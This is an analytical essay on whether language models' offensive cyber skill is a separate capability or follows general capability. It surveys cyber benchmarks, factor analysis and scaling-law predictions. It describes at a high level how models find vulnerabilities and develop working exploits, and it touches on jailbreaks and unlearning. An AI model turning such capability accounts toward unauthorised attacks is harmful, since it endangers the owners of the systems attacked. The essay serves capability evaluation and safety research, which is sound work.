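# Is offensive cyber skill in language models a separate capability, or does it follow general capability?

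## What cyber tests measure, and what makes a skill a separate factor

Large language models are programs that learn to produce text, including computer code, from very large collections of writing. Many can also run commands and work through long tasks on a computer, and developers call these models agents. Offensive cyber skill is the ability to find weaknesses in software or networks and use them without the owner's permission. Developers and government institutes measure it closely because it can help criminals break in as well as help security teams find their own weak points.

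Models that score high on mathematics and programming tests usually score high on other tests, including security. Cyber skill may therefore be just general capability applied to security problems. If it is a separate capability, developers might be able to limit it through data filtering (removing selected material from training data so that a model does not acquire an unwanted capability). Otherwise, they could weaken it only by weakening the whole model. Whether it is separate depends on what the tests measure and what pattern of scores would count as a separate skill.

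### Kinds of cyber test

The simplest tests are sets of questions. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses 4,157 multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule.) The security part, WMDP-Cyber, has 2,225 questions with four options each. The score is the share answered correctly, so guessing yields about 25%. Li and colleagues think a low score suggests that a model lacks knowledge an attacker would need, but a high score does not show that the model could act on what it knows.

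Capture-the-flag tasks do require action. The organisers of a security competition hide a string of characters in a target system, and competitors solve the task by retrieving it. *Cybench* (2024), by Zhang, Perry and colleagues, uses 40 professional-level tasks from four competitions, in six categories that include cryptography and web security. An agent scores 1 if it retrieves the string and 0 otherwise, though a separate mode splits each task into smaller questions and gives partial credit. The competitions also recorded how long the first human team took to solve each task, from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes, which gives a measure of difficulty independent of the models. In 2024, no model working without the smaller questions solved a task that had taken the first team more than 11 minutes. By June 2026, the research group Epoch AI had found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview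 had essentially saturated Cybench (*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). A test is saturated when leading models score near the attainable maximum, so it no longer separates them.

Other tests use flaws from real software. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 projects. The agent receives a written description of a flaw and the code from before the repair, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. An attempt counts only if the input crashes the unrepaired program but not the repaired one. The score is the percentage of flaws the agent reproduces. Epoch AI judged about 5% of the descriptions too vague to identify the flaw, and suspects that this test, too, is close to saturation.

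Reproducing a crash falls short of exploit development, which means turning a known weakness into a working means of unauthorised action. Two benchmarks from May 2026 measure exploit development. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 known bugs in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It grades each attempt on 16 capabilities, ordered from reaching the faulty code, through crashing the program, to running code of the attacker's choice. Automatic checks grade all 16, with no human or AI judge. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is larger, with 898 vulnerabilities from ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, and has no partial credit. The agent must retrieve a protected string, and a second AI agent must then confirm that the first used the intended flaw.

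Raw percentages on such tests can understate a model's performance because some tasks can't be solved. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (17%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120. The benchmark's creators estimated for Epoch AI that 60 to 70% of the flaws in the collection permit a full exploit. If 65% do, Mythos Preview succeeded on 27% of the solvable tasks.

The scoring rule also affects how much information a test yields. On ExploitBench, the eight publicly available models routinely reached the faulty code and caused crashes, but only one ran code of its choice, on one bug and with its developer's own software around it. If only the top of the ladder had counted as a pass, nearly all the models would have scored zero, and a test on which models tie cannot correlate with anything. Lee and Brumley use the ladder to draw the stronger conclusion that crashing a program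 and taking control of it are different capabilities, which require different expertise in people.

Cyber ranges are simulated networks that test whether an agent can complete a chain of attack steps. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built two. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes a corporate network with 32 steps and an industrial control system with 7. Agents are usually scored by the average number of steps they complete. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish both ranges, in 6 of 10 attempts on the corporate network and 3 of 10 on the industrial one, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A similar private test from the security company Irregular counts only runs that reach the final objective. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* defends this design on the grounds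 that models often do well on isolated tasks but fail to sequence them or recover from their own errors.

These benchmarks largely leave out vulnerability discovery, which means finding a weakness that nobody has pointed out. Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for this skill when it looked in June 2026. An analysis of "cyber scores" therefore mostly covers exploit development and capture-the-flag tasks.

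### Correlations, components and loadings

Two tests correlate if models that score high on one also tend to score high on the other. A rank correlation compares only the order in which the two tests place the models. It is 1 if the orders are the same, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one reverses the other. Across the benchmarks that Epoch AI compared, the median rank correlation was 0.73. The median was only somewhat higher for two benchmarks from the same category, such as two mathematics tests (0.79), than for two from different categories (0.68).

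A factor is an unobserved quantity that researchers infer from how scores on several tests vary together. A general factor is one on which nearly all the tests depend, and most writers interpret it as general capability. Psychologists have long known that people's scores on different mental tests vary together, and they call what the tests have in common Spearman's g-factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies the idea to language models, treating 39 models as the test-takers and 14 benchmarks as the tests.

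A test's loading on a factor is how strongly its score depends on that factor. Tests usually load on more than one factor. The essay *A benchmark is a sensor* compares a benchmark to a measuring instrument and gives the example of SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test that is highly sensitive to skill at long coding tasks and somewhat sensitive to mathematical skill.

Principal component analysis is a common first step in analyzing such a table. It finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of the remainder, and so on. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component accounted for about half the variation in the data behind Epoch's general index. The tests that made up the bulk of this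 component all had positive weights of similar size, from 0.19 to 0.30, so a model that scores high on it is good at most things.

The second component was much smaller, on the border of what random data would produce. Tests of carrying out office or computer tasks had positive weights, while video understanding and hard mathematics had negative ones. Anthropic's Claude models took the top five places on this component, which explains the title. Epoch AI filled the table's many gaps with estimates based on similar models, which may well make the scores look more orderly than they are.

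The analysis found no cyber component, but it could only detect factors that several of its tests share. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* acknowledges that the general index contains almost no cyber benchmarks, so a cyber component could not have appeared even if one exists.

### Predicting a score, and what the prediction leaves over

The general index in question is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. They use an item response model, a tool from educational testing that places test-takers and tests on one scale and predicts scores with an S-shaped curve:

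expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Each model has a capability, and each test has a difficulty and a slope. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope sets how fast the score rises around that point, so it acts as a factor loading. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives WeirdML and ARC-AGI the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

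Ho and colleagues could not observe capability, difficulty or slope directly, so they searched for the values that best fit 1,324 recorded scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Those scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The method still works because the models were tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks. If two models have one benchmark in common, each one's results elsewhere help to place the other. The published index has since grown to 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and the current fitting method also gives a range of plausible values for each model. The scale is arbitrary, since adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

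A residual is a model's actual score minus the score predicted from its general capability. In an invented example, a cyber test has difficulty 150 and slope 0.10, and a model has an ECI of 155. The curve gives a predicted score of σ(0.10 × 5) = σ(0.5), or 62%. If the model scores 74%, its residual is +12 percentage points. On the same curve, 74% corresponds to an ECI of about 160.5, so the model performs about 5.5 index points above its general level on this test. Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI, a version of the index that uses only cyber benchmarks, uses the same conversion from scores to index points.

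If a much stronger model, with an ECI of 185, has the same 5.5-point advantage, it scores 98% instead of the predicted 97%. The real difference in skill produces a residual of only about one percentage point. Small residuals on a saturated test are therefore no evidence that cyber skill follows general capability.

Residuals also appear in real data. Ho and colleagues' predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model repairs faults in real software projects, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above its prediction and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored below. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models beat their predictions and several Claude models fell short. Ho and colleagues read this pattern as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimise for different things. They also acknowledge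 that a single number cannot fully describe a model. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI while being very capable in its own field.

### When residuals amount to a factor

With these pieces the question takes an exact form. For any one model and any one cyber test:

cyber score = (loading × general factor) + (loading × cyber factor) + test-specific part + noise

Each test has its own general loading and its own cyber loading. The sum works better on the scale inside the S-curve, where a point of capability counts the same everywhere, than on raw percentages. The test-specific part covers whatever helps a model on this test only, such as familiarity with one browser engine. Noise is the variation between repeated runs of the same model on the same test. A cyber factor is what cyber tests still have in common after the general factor is removed, and the dispute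 is over whether the tests' loadings on it are near zero.

A single surprising result cannot settle whether cyber skill is a separate factor. Wang and colleagues found that models fine-tuned for software engineering, particularly for the coding benchmark SWE-bench, solved at most 2.0% of CyberGym. A separate cyber factor would produce such a gap, but so would something specific to CyberGym. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to SWE-bench often requiring a local change to the code, while CyberGym requires reasoning across a whole project. If they are right, the missing skill may have nothing to do with security.

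We can distinguish the two possibilities by checking whether residuals on several cyber tests are correlated across models. The table gives invented residuals, in percentage points, for four models. The Test A residuals are the same in both scenarios.

| Model | Test A | Test B, if A is an odd test | Test C, if A is an odd test | Test B, if there is a cyber factor | Test C, if there is a cyber factor |
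|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +12 | +1 | −1 | +7 | +4 |
| 2 | −10 | +2 | +1 | −3 | −8 |
| 3 | +9 | 0 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| 4 | −11 | −1 | 0 | −6 | −2 |

Test A has large residuals in both cases, so someone who saw only that test might conclude that cyber is a separate skill. In the odd-test columns, a model's surplus on A is almost no help in predicting its results on B and C. In the cyber-factor columns, models 1 and 3 score above their predictions on every test, and models 2 and 4 score below theirs.

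After the general factor is removed, test-specific parts and noise should be unrelated from one test to the next, so only the cyber factor can make two sets of residuals correlate. If every quantity has a variance of 1, the correlation between the residuals on two tests equals the product of their loadings on the cyber factor. Estimating the loadings takes at least three tests, because two tests give only one correlation for two unknown loadings, while three give three correlations for three. For example, invented correlations of 0.48 (A with B), 0.40 (A with C) and 0.30 (B with C) imply loadings of 0.8 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.5 for C. A fourth test makes it possible to check whether the pattern holds.

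Confirmatory factor analysis does this systematically. The researcher states in advance which tests depend on which factors, then checks how well that structure reproduces the observed correlations. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard to separate real differences in capability from measurement noise. For cyber skill, the natural approach is to compare a structure that has only a general factor with one that adds a cyber factor.

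Even then, residuals that move together might reflect something other than security skill. Most cyber tests involve long sessions of typing commands and reading the output, and so do many coding tests. If the general index is based mostly on question-and-answer tests, a model that is good at long computer tasks will score higher than the index predicts across cyber benchmarks. A model that often refuses security requests will score lower across them, even if it has the skill. A convincing cyber factor would still have to appear when cyber tests are compared with coding tests of similar length and format, using models that make a full attempt at the tasks.

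### Prediction, common cause and control

People who say that cyber skill "is just general capability" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often used to support another.

People who say that cyber skill follows general capability may mean that general scores predict cyber scores. This claim describes a pattern among existing models, and anyone with enough scores can check it. It is true whenever loadings on the general factor are large and the remaining terms are small, whatever the reason.

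They may instead mean that both kinds of score have a common cause. Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay for all of that work. General scores predict cyber scores in both worlds, but in the contingent world the prediction would fail for a developer that stopped spending on security or spent on little else. Epoch AI counts the Claude component as a little evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

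They may instead mean that training cannot change one skill without the other. Data filtering depends on this claim being false. Correlations among finished models cannot test it, because it concerns what would happen if a developer trained a model differently. A common cause does not settle the question either, because two skills can draw on the same reasoning ability while one also needs knowledge that a developer could withhold.

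Li and colleagues tested whether a model can lose hazardous cyber knowledge while keeping its general knowledge, though they tested only knowledge, not skill. They altered a small model, Zephyr-7B, to make it forget hazardous material. Its WMDP-Cyber score fell from 42.9% to 24.9%, the level of guessing, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The model lost more on closely related material, with its score on MMLU's computer security questions falling from 63% to 50%.

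## The case that cyber skill follows general capability

The argument for this view has four premises. Models that score higher on one test tend to score higher on very different tests. A few dimensions capture most of the differences between models. Those dimensions also predict scores on complex agent tasks that weren't used to define them. Finally, security work is mostly reading code, reasoning about it and persisting after failed attempts, and a model that improves at these things also improves at many others. If all four premises are true, general scores should predict cyber scores closely, leaving little for a separate cyber factor to explain.

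### Scores on unrelated tests rise together

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) applied the methods of human intelligence research to 591 language models, selected from 3,862 on a public leaderboard after removing near-duplicates. Their 12 tests covered reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with the usual 0.45 to 0.50 for people.

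The 12 tests had an average loading of 0.81 on the general factor, and a set of mathematics questions had the highest, at 0.96. Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variance that the factor accounts for. That share averaged 65.6%, compared with the 40 to 50% that general factors usually account for in people.

Ilić and Gignac had also expected four narrower factors, one for each kind of test, but that structure did not fit the data. They found a single narrower factor, which combined reading with knowledge and had an average loading of 0.50. So tests with clearly different content may not separate in the scores, and this could also be true of coding and security tests. But the reading and knowledge factor also shows that a smaller factor can exist alongside a strong general one. Ilić and Gignac add that their tests were fairly similar, which may have made the general factor look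 stronger than it is.

Epoch AI's rank correlations, which have a median of 0.73, point the same way. Epoch AI's data page gives the number of benchmarks as both 17 and 15, and its account of the analysis swaps the medians for pairs within a category and pairs from different categories. Epoch AI's newsletter on the same analysis confirms that there were 15 benchmarks and that the higher median belongs to pairs within a category. The categories were mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", with none for security.

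Some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common, and the correlations partly reflect release dates, since newer models do better on almost everything. Epoch AI also compared each benchmark with its general index. The median correlation was 0.90, which is unsurprising because the index is built from these benchmarks. The lowest was 0.46, so a benchmark can be part of a general index and still correlate only loosely with it.

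Scores on different tests may rise together because of model size rather than a shared ability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor and the first principal component largely reflect size, because larger models do better on most tests. Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities and those capabilities influence the scores. The dominant factor disappeared, and the model predicted scores on unfamiliar tests better than the standard method did.

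This objection weakens the claim that a common ability underlies the scores more than it weakens the claim that one score predicts another, since scores that both rise with model size will still predict each other. Parameter count also explains only about 29% of the variance in the general factor, based on the correlation of 0.54 in Ilić and Gignac's data.

### From a few dimensions to a prediction

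*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses these correlations to forecast scores. Researchers normally obtain a scaling law by training a series of similar models with increasing computing power and fitting a curve to the results. This is expensive, and the curve holds only for models built the same way. An observational scaling law is instead fitted to many existing models and predicts a score from a few capability dimensions.

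Ruan and colleagues collected 77 models from 21 families. A family is one developer's set of models, built to the same recipe in different sizes, such as Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Some families, including StarCoder and CodeLlama, specialised in code. The eight benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense (three tests), grade-school mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English.

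The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores. It was a weighted average of all the tests, and Ruan and colleagues interpreted it as general capability. The second component emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly programming. Together the three explained about 97%. The strongest form of the view therefore requires cyber skill to be predictable from a few general dimensions, one of them close to programming, rather than from a single number.

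Two equations connect training to task scores. The first gives the capabilities of a model from the computing power that went into training it:

capabilities = (family's efficiency) × log(training compute) + (family's baseline)

Here "capabilities" means a model's values on the three components. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Ruan and colleagues estimated it as six times the number of parameters times the amount of training text. Within each model family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit). The same amount of compute produced different levels of capability in different families.

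The second equation turns capabilities into a score on some other task, using the same S-curve σ as an item response model:

task score = σ(weights × capabilities + constant)

The model family appears only in the first equation, so two models with the same capabilities should get the same task score, whoever trained them and on whatever data. Sceptics of a cyber factor believe this holds for security tasks. The second equation would fail for those tasks if a model trained heavily on security material outscored other models with the same general capabilities.

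Anyone can also calculate a model's capabilities directly from its test scores, so the method works even for models such as GPT-4, whose training compute OpenAI has not published.

### How good the predictions were

Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to weaker models and tested them on stronger ones. In the main setup, they used 47 models with no more training compute than the smallest Llama 2 model for fitting and 30 larger ones for testing. On some tasks, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, scores stayed near chance and then rose abruptly as models grew, so earlier researchers had called these tasks emergent. The component scores predicted these rises much better than training compute did. They also published their formulas in May 2024 and later checked them against 20 newer models, for which the predictions were reasonably accurate.

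The agent predictions matter more for security. AgentBench and AgentBoard test models on tasks that require a series of actions. Ruan and colleagues held out the top-scoring 10% of models on each, including GPT-4 on both and Claude 2 on AgentBench. They accurately predicted these models' scores from models that scored more than 10 percentage points lower.

Programming ability, measured by HumanEval (a test of writing short programs), had the largest weight in both formulas, followed by general knowledge on AgentBench and grade-school mathematics on AgentBoard. Capture-the-flag tasks resemble these agent tasks in form. In both, the model issues commands, reads the results and decides what to do next.

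The word "accurately" overstates the evidence. The full list has only 27 models of this kind, so the held-out 10% is about three models at most. When Ruan and colleagues held out 20% of the models on AgentBench instead, the predictions were somewhat too low.

The predicted tasks included the agent collections, arithmetic, word puzzles, science questions and competition mathematics, but no security tasks. Anyone who applies the method to cyber skill assumes that security tasks behave like these.

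### A worked prediction

The published formula for AgentBench shows how the method works in practice. For models in the Llama 2 chat family it is:

score = 0.01 + 0.99 × σ(log₁₀(compute) − 5.52)

Compute is measured in units of 10²¹ operations, and scores run from 0 to 1. Training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model took 840 units. The base-10 logarithm of 840 is 2.92, and subtracting 5.52 gives −2.60. The S-curve converts −2.60 to 0.069, which gives a predicted score of about 0.08. Ten times as much compute would raise the predicted score to 0.18.

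The calculation for GPT-4 must start from test scores. The table uses the published weights and the June 2023 version's scores, except for the mathematics score of 0.90, which is an assumption.

| Test | Weight | GPT-4's score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 2.34 | 0.864 | 2.022 |
| ARC-C (science questions) | 0.82 | 0.963 | 0.790 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.32 | 0.953 | 0.305 |
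| Winogrande (common sense) | 0.54 | 0.875 | 0.473 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 0.60 | 0.590 | 0.354 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | −0.42 | 0.90 | −0.378 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 2.63 | 0.872 | 2.293 |
| Constant | | | −6.370 |
| Total | | | −0.511 |

The S-curve turns −0.511 into a predicted score of 0.375, or about 0.38. Any mathematics score between 0.80 and 1.00 gives a prediction between 0.37 and 0.39.

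The two forms of the formula together imply that a Llama 2 chat model would need about 120 times the compute of the 70-billion-parameter version to reach GPT-4's predicted score. They also imply that a gain of 38 percentage points on HumanEval has the same effect as ten times the compute. Those who think cyber skill follows general capability expect a similar formula, with its own weights and constant, to fit a cyber test about as well.

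### What security work consists of

The case for such a formula is stronger if security tasks draw on the same abilities as other work with code. Anthropic's own researchers say they do. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (April 2026) wrote that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to have its cyber capabilities, which they described as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". They added that the same improvements made the model better at both exploiting and repairing vulnerabilities.

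Their description of vulnerability discovery supports this. They gave the model a program with its source code, in an environment cut off from the internet, and asked it in one paragraph to find a security vulnerability. The model typically read the code, formed a hypothesis about a weakness, ran the program to check it, and repeated this until it had a finding or gave up. Programmers follow the same cycle when they look for ordinary bugs.

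Persistence also came from repetition, as the researchers ran this procedure about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD. The runs cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The people running the procedure did not need to be security specialists. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training used the model to obtain working exploits overnight.

Carlini and colleagues tested Mythos Preview and an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, on developing exploits for Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla had since fixed. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. An improvement this large seems at first to count against the view that cyber skill follows general capability.

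A moderate gain in general skill can have a very large effect on a task with many steps. Suppose, as an invented example, that an exploit requires ten steps in a row. A model that completes each step 60% of the time finishes the whole task in 0.6% of attempts, while one that completes each step 95% of the time finishes it in 60%. The success rate for the whole task rises about a hundredfold, though the rate for each step rises much less, and none of the steps has to require a skill specific to security.

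Mythos Preview improved broadly. In the system card released with the model, Anthropic (2026) reports a "striking leap" over Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks. This fits the view that cyber skill follows general capability, but it does not show that the general improvement was large enough to produce the cyber improvement. Epoch AI placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on its Cyber-ECI, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. If Anthropic's explanation is complete, the model's general capability should have been ahead by a similar amount.

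Anthropic's statement is also weaker evidence than an experiment, because it describes what the company set out to train. A model can learn about security from ordinary code and public discussion of past flaws even if no one intends it to. To test the explanation, a developer would have to train two versions of a model, with the same general improvements but different amounts of security material, and compare their cyber scores.

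### Security knowledge and general scores

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared general and cyber scores directly while investigating whether tests that developers present as safety tests measure general capability. They extracted the first principal component from 26 chat models' scores on 12 general benchmarks. It explained 70.8% of the variation in those scores, and they used each model's position on it as its capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between the models' capability scores and their scores on each safety benchmark.

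One of these benchmarks was WMDP-Cyber, the multiple-choice test of hazardous security knowledge. The share of correct answers had a correlation of 0.86 with general capability. Ren and colleagues report this as −86.0% because they reversed the scale, so that a higher score meant fewer correct answers and therefore greater safety. The correlations for hazardous biology and chemistry were 0.875 and 0.811, so security knowledge followed general capability about as closely as hazardous knowledge in those two fields did.

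The method does not produce high correlations for everything. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training, had correlations with capability between −0.28 and −0.43. Ren and colleagues warn of the "jangle fallacy", the mistake of thinking two things differ because they have different names. On this view, "cyber knowledge" may be another name for what general knowledge tests already measure.

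Yet a correlation of 0.86 accounts for only 74% of the variation in rank, leaving about a quarter unexplained. The 26 models also ranged from one with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, which is hundreds of times larger, so almost any test would rank them in much the same order. WMDP-Cyber also measures only knowledge, not the ability to carry out attacks.

### A capture-the-flag test and general scores

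Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) compares models on tasks that require action. The lab tested 18 models, three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 21 sets of results. Each model had one run at each of the 40 Cybench tasks, with a limit of 30 messages and three submitted answers. DeepSeek-R1 did best, solving ten tasks (25%).

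Shanghai AI Lab compared models' results on capture-the-flag tasks with a general capability score from 0 to 1. Models below 0.4 solved almost none of the tasks, and those above 0.8 solved at least 20%. The lab concluded that a model poses a risk on such tasks only after its capability passes a threshold. It reasoned that the tasks require several abilities at once, so a weak model fails early however much it knows about security.

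The threshold is less sharp than this suggests. Mistral Small 3.1 has a capability score of about 0.25 by the laboratory's formula, yet it solved two tasks, while Qwen-3-8b without reasoning scores about 0.56 and solved none. An S-curve would produce the same general pattern without any threshold, since scores near its lower end are all close to zero.

A more serious problem is that half of the capability score comes from four tests of security and IT knowledge, so comparing that score with Cybench partly means comparing cyber tests with each other. However, Shanghai AI Lab published the individual results, which allow a comparison without the security tests. The average of the 11 general tests in the published table, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, has a rank correlation of about 0.89 with Cybench. The lab's main finding therefore does not depend on the security half of its score.

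Even the exceptions offer some support for the general view, because these models' apparent extra cyber skill may be general skill at agent tasks. GPT-4o solved 17.5% of the Cybench tasks and Qwen-3-8b without reasoning solved none, although their general averages are almost the same (0.51 and 0.49). Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning solved twice as many as QwQ-32b, again with nearly equal averages. In both pairs, the model that did better on Cybench also scored far higher on GAIA, a test of everyday assistant tasks such as searching the web and working with files. GPT-4o scored 34.6% against 12.7% for Qwen-3-8b, and Claude scored 56.4% against 8.5% for QwQ-32b. GAIA alone has a rank correlation of about 0.86 with Cybench.

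The three models the laboratory tested both ways give the most direct evidence, because each comparison holds the model constant. The table shows their percentage scores on a mathematics competition (AIME 2024), the four knowledge tests (averaged), and Cybench.

| Model | AIME, reasoning off → on | Security and IT knowledge, off → on | Cybench, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8b | 20.0 → 56.7 | 79.9 → 78.3 | 0 → 5 |
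| Qwen-3-32b | 33.3 → 76.7 | 83.4 → 84.1 | 5 → 17.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30.0 → 60.0 | 85.3 → 86.6 | 20 → 22.5 |

Reasoning greatly improved the mathematics scores and hardly changed the knowledge scores. All three models also solved more Cybench tasks with reasoning, which suggests that it helps with capture-the-flag tasks as well as mathematics, even when security knowledge stays the same. However, only Qwen-3-32b's gain of five tasks is substantial. Qwen-3-8b solved two more tasks and Claude one more, and these gains could be chance because each task was run only once.

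### The shortage of cyber tests

The main objection to this argument is that most of its evidence comes from datasets with few or no cyber tests. Ruan and colleagues did not predict performance on any security task, and Epoch AI's correlation matrix contains no security benchmark. Ilić and Gignac included some computer security questions but combined them with questions on marketing, global facts and miscellaneous subjects into a single score. Even a strong general factor in such data cannot show how closely a test that was left out would follow it.

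Defenders of the view can reply that observational scaling laws are meant to predict results on tests that weren't used to fit them. Ruan and colleagues derived their components from a handful of simple tests, then predicted performance on agent tasks, science questions and competition mathematics. Security would have to be unusual to be an exception, and critics need to explain why it is. Where cyber tests appear alongside general ones, the correlations are high, at 0.86 for security knowledge and about 0.89 for capture-the-flag tasks.

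This is a good reason to expect general scores to predict most of the variation in cyber scores, at least across models that differ widely in capability, but a much weaker reason to think the remaining variation has no pattern. Ren and colleagues had one cyber test, and the comparison between Shanghai AI Lab's general tests and capture-the-flag results uses only Cybench. A single test can't distinguish a cyber skill that would show up across tests from a quirk of that test. Epoch AI had gathered roughly fifteen cyber benchmarks by June 2026, which makes it possible to check whether models that do better on one cyber test than their general scores predict also do so on others.

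## The case that cyber skill is partly separate, or is several skills

General capability might not account for cyber scores, for two possible reasons. Security tests may share a cyber factor, something they have in common that remains after controlling for general capability. Or finding flaws, exploiting them and avoiding detection may be separate skills rather than a single cyber skill.

If models have a single cyber skill that is partly separate from general capability, a model that scores higher on one security test than its general scores predict should tend to do so on other security tests too. General scores may also predict cyber scores badly because cyber skill is several skills, and then this pattern need not appear.

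### The second component

Epoch AI's second component, which is typical of Claude models, is the clearest sign of a further dimension in general benchmarks. Epoch AI used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. It kept the best score when a model had several reasoning settings, and it estimated missing scores using weighted averages from the five most similar models.

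Epoch AI then compared its components with those from random tables of the same shape to see how large a component can get by chance. The second component was borderline, and all the later ones looked like noise.

The office and computer tests with the largest positive weights are The Agent Company (0.42), OSUniverse (0.37) and OSWorld (0.35). Tests with negative weights include video understanding (−0.35), physical intuition from pictures (−0.28) and the hardest tier of the FrontierMath problems (−0.26). GPT-5 has one of the five lowest scores on this component, though it was one of the most capable models at the time, so the component describes a model's mix of strengths and weaknesses rather than its overall capability.

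A model that scores high on this component would probably do better on several cyber tests than its general capability predicts, because those tests are also long computer tasks. This pattern would look like a cyber factor unless the analysis also included long computer tasks from outside security.

### One ability, or many that developers pay for

Epoch AI's "deep" world (one underlying ability) and "contingent" world (many abilities, each trained for separately) produce similar scores. In an invented example, a developer's three releases score 40, 55 and 70 on a coding test and 30, 45 and 60 on a security test. In the deep world, one improvement raised both scores each time. In the contingent world, one team collected coding data and another collected security data before each release. The six scores are the same in both worlds, and a difference would appear only if the security team stopped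 work.

The history of AI contains examples of both. AlphaGo played go better than any person and could do nothing else, whereas early language models overtook specialised programs on many language tasks by learning to predict text from the web. Epoch AI thinks the large sums developers spend on training data and practice environments for particular industries may be better evidence for the contingent world than the second component is. But this spending isn't decisive either, because practice in one industry might also improve a model's work in others.

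Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview suggests instead that cyber skill follows general capability. If the company really did no explicit security training, the model's cyber skill improved as a side effect of other training.

Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) returned to the question in August 2026 with newer evidence but left it open. Models had improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch AI keeps secret, so developers are unlikely to have trained them on it. They also did nearly as well at rebuilding large software packages in rare programming languages as in common ones. Both results suggest that skills carry over to unfamiliar material. Epoch AI is less sure about tasks whose results are hard to check. Most cyber benchmarks are easy to check because the agent either retrieves the string or doesn't. The evidence therefore gives some reason to expect general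 training to help with them. It is less relevant to tasks that are harder to check, such as judging which of a hundred weaknesses matters most.

Epoch AI also suggests that a deep ability might consist of reasoning coherently over long texts, which its general index may largely reflect. Before the measure saturated, the index correlated strongly with the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. If Epoch AI's suggestion is right, cyber scores would follow the general index most closely where the main difficulty is long, coherent work, and less closely where it is specialist knowledge.

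A direct test would check whether scores on an unusual task that was absent from the models' training data follow general capability. Epoch AI sees two obstacles. Outsiders don't know what the training data contained, and benchmarks on which leading models do badly attract more attention than others, which makes exceptions seem more common than they are. Security is a poor subject for this test because solutions to old competitions are widely published online.

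### Analyses that find several dimensions

Other researchers have found more structure than one large component and a doubtful second one. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a broad collection of language tests. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, well below the 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found in their larger sample. Using a method that balances accuracy against simplicity, they chose three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). Together, these factors accounted for 82% of the variation.

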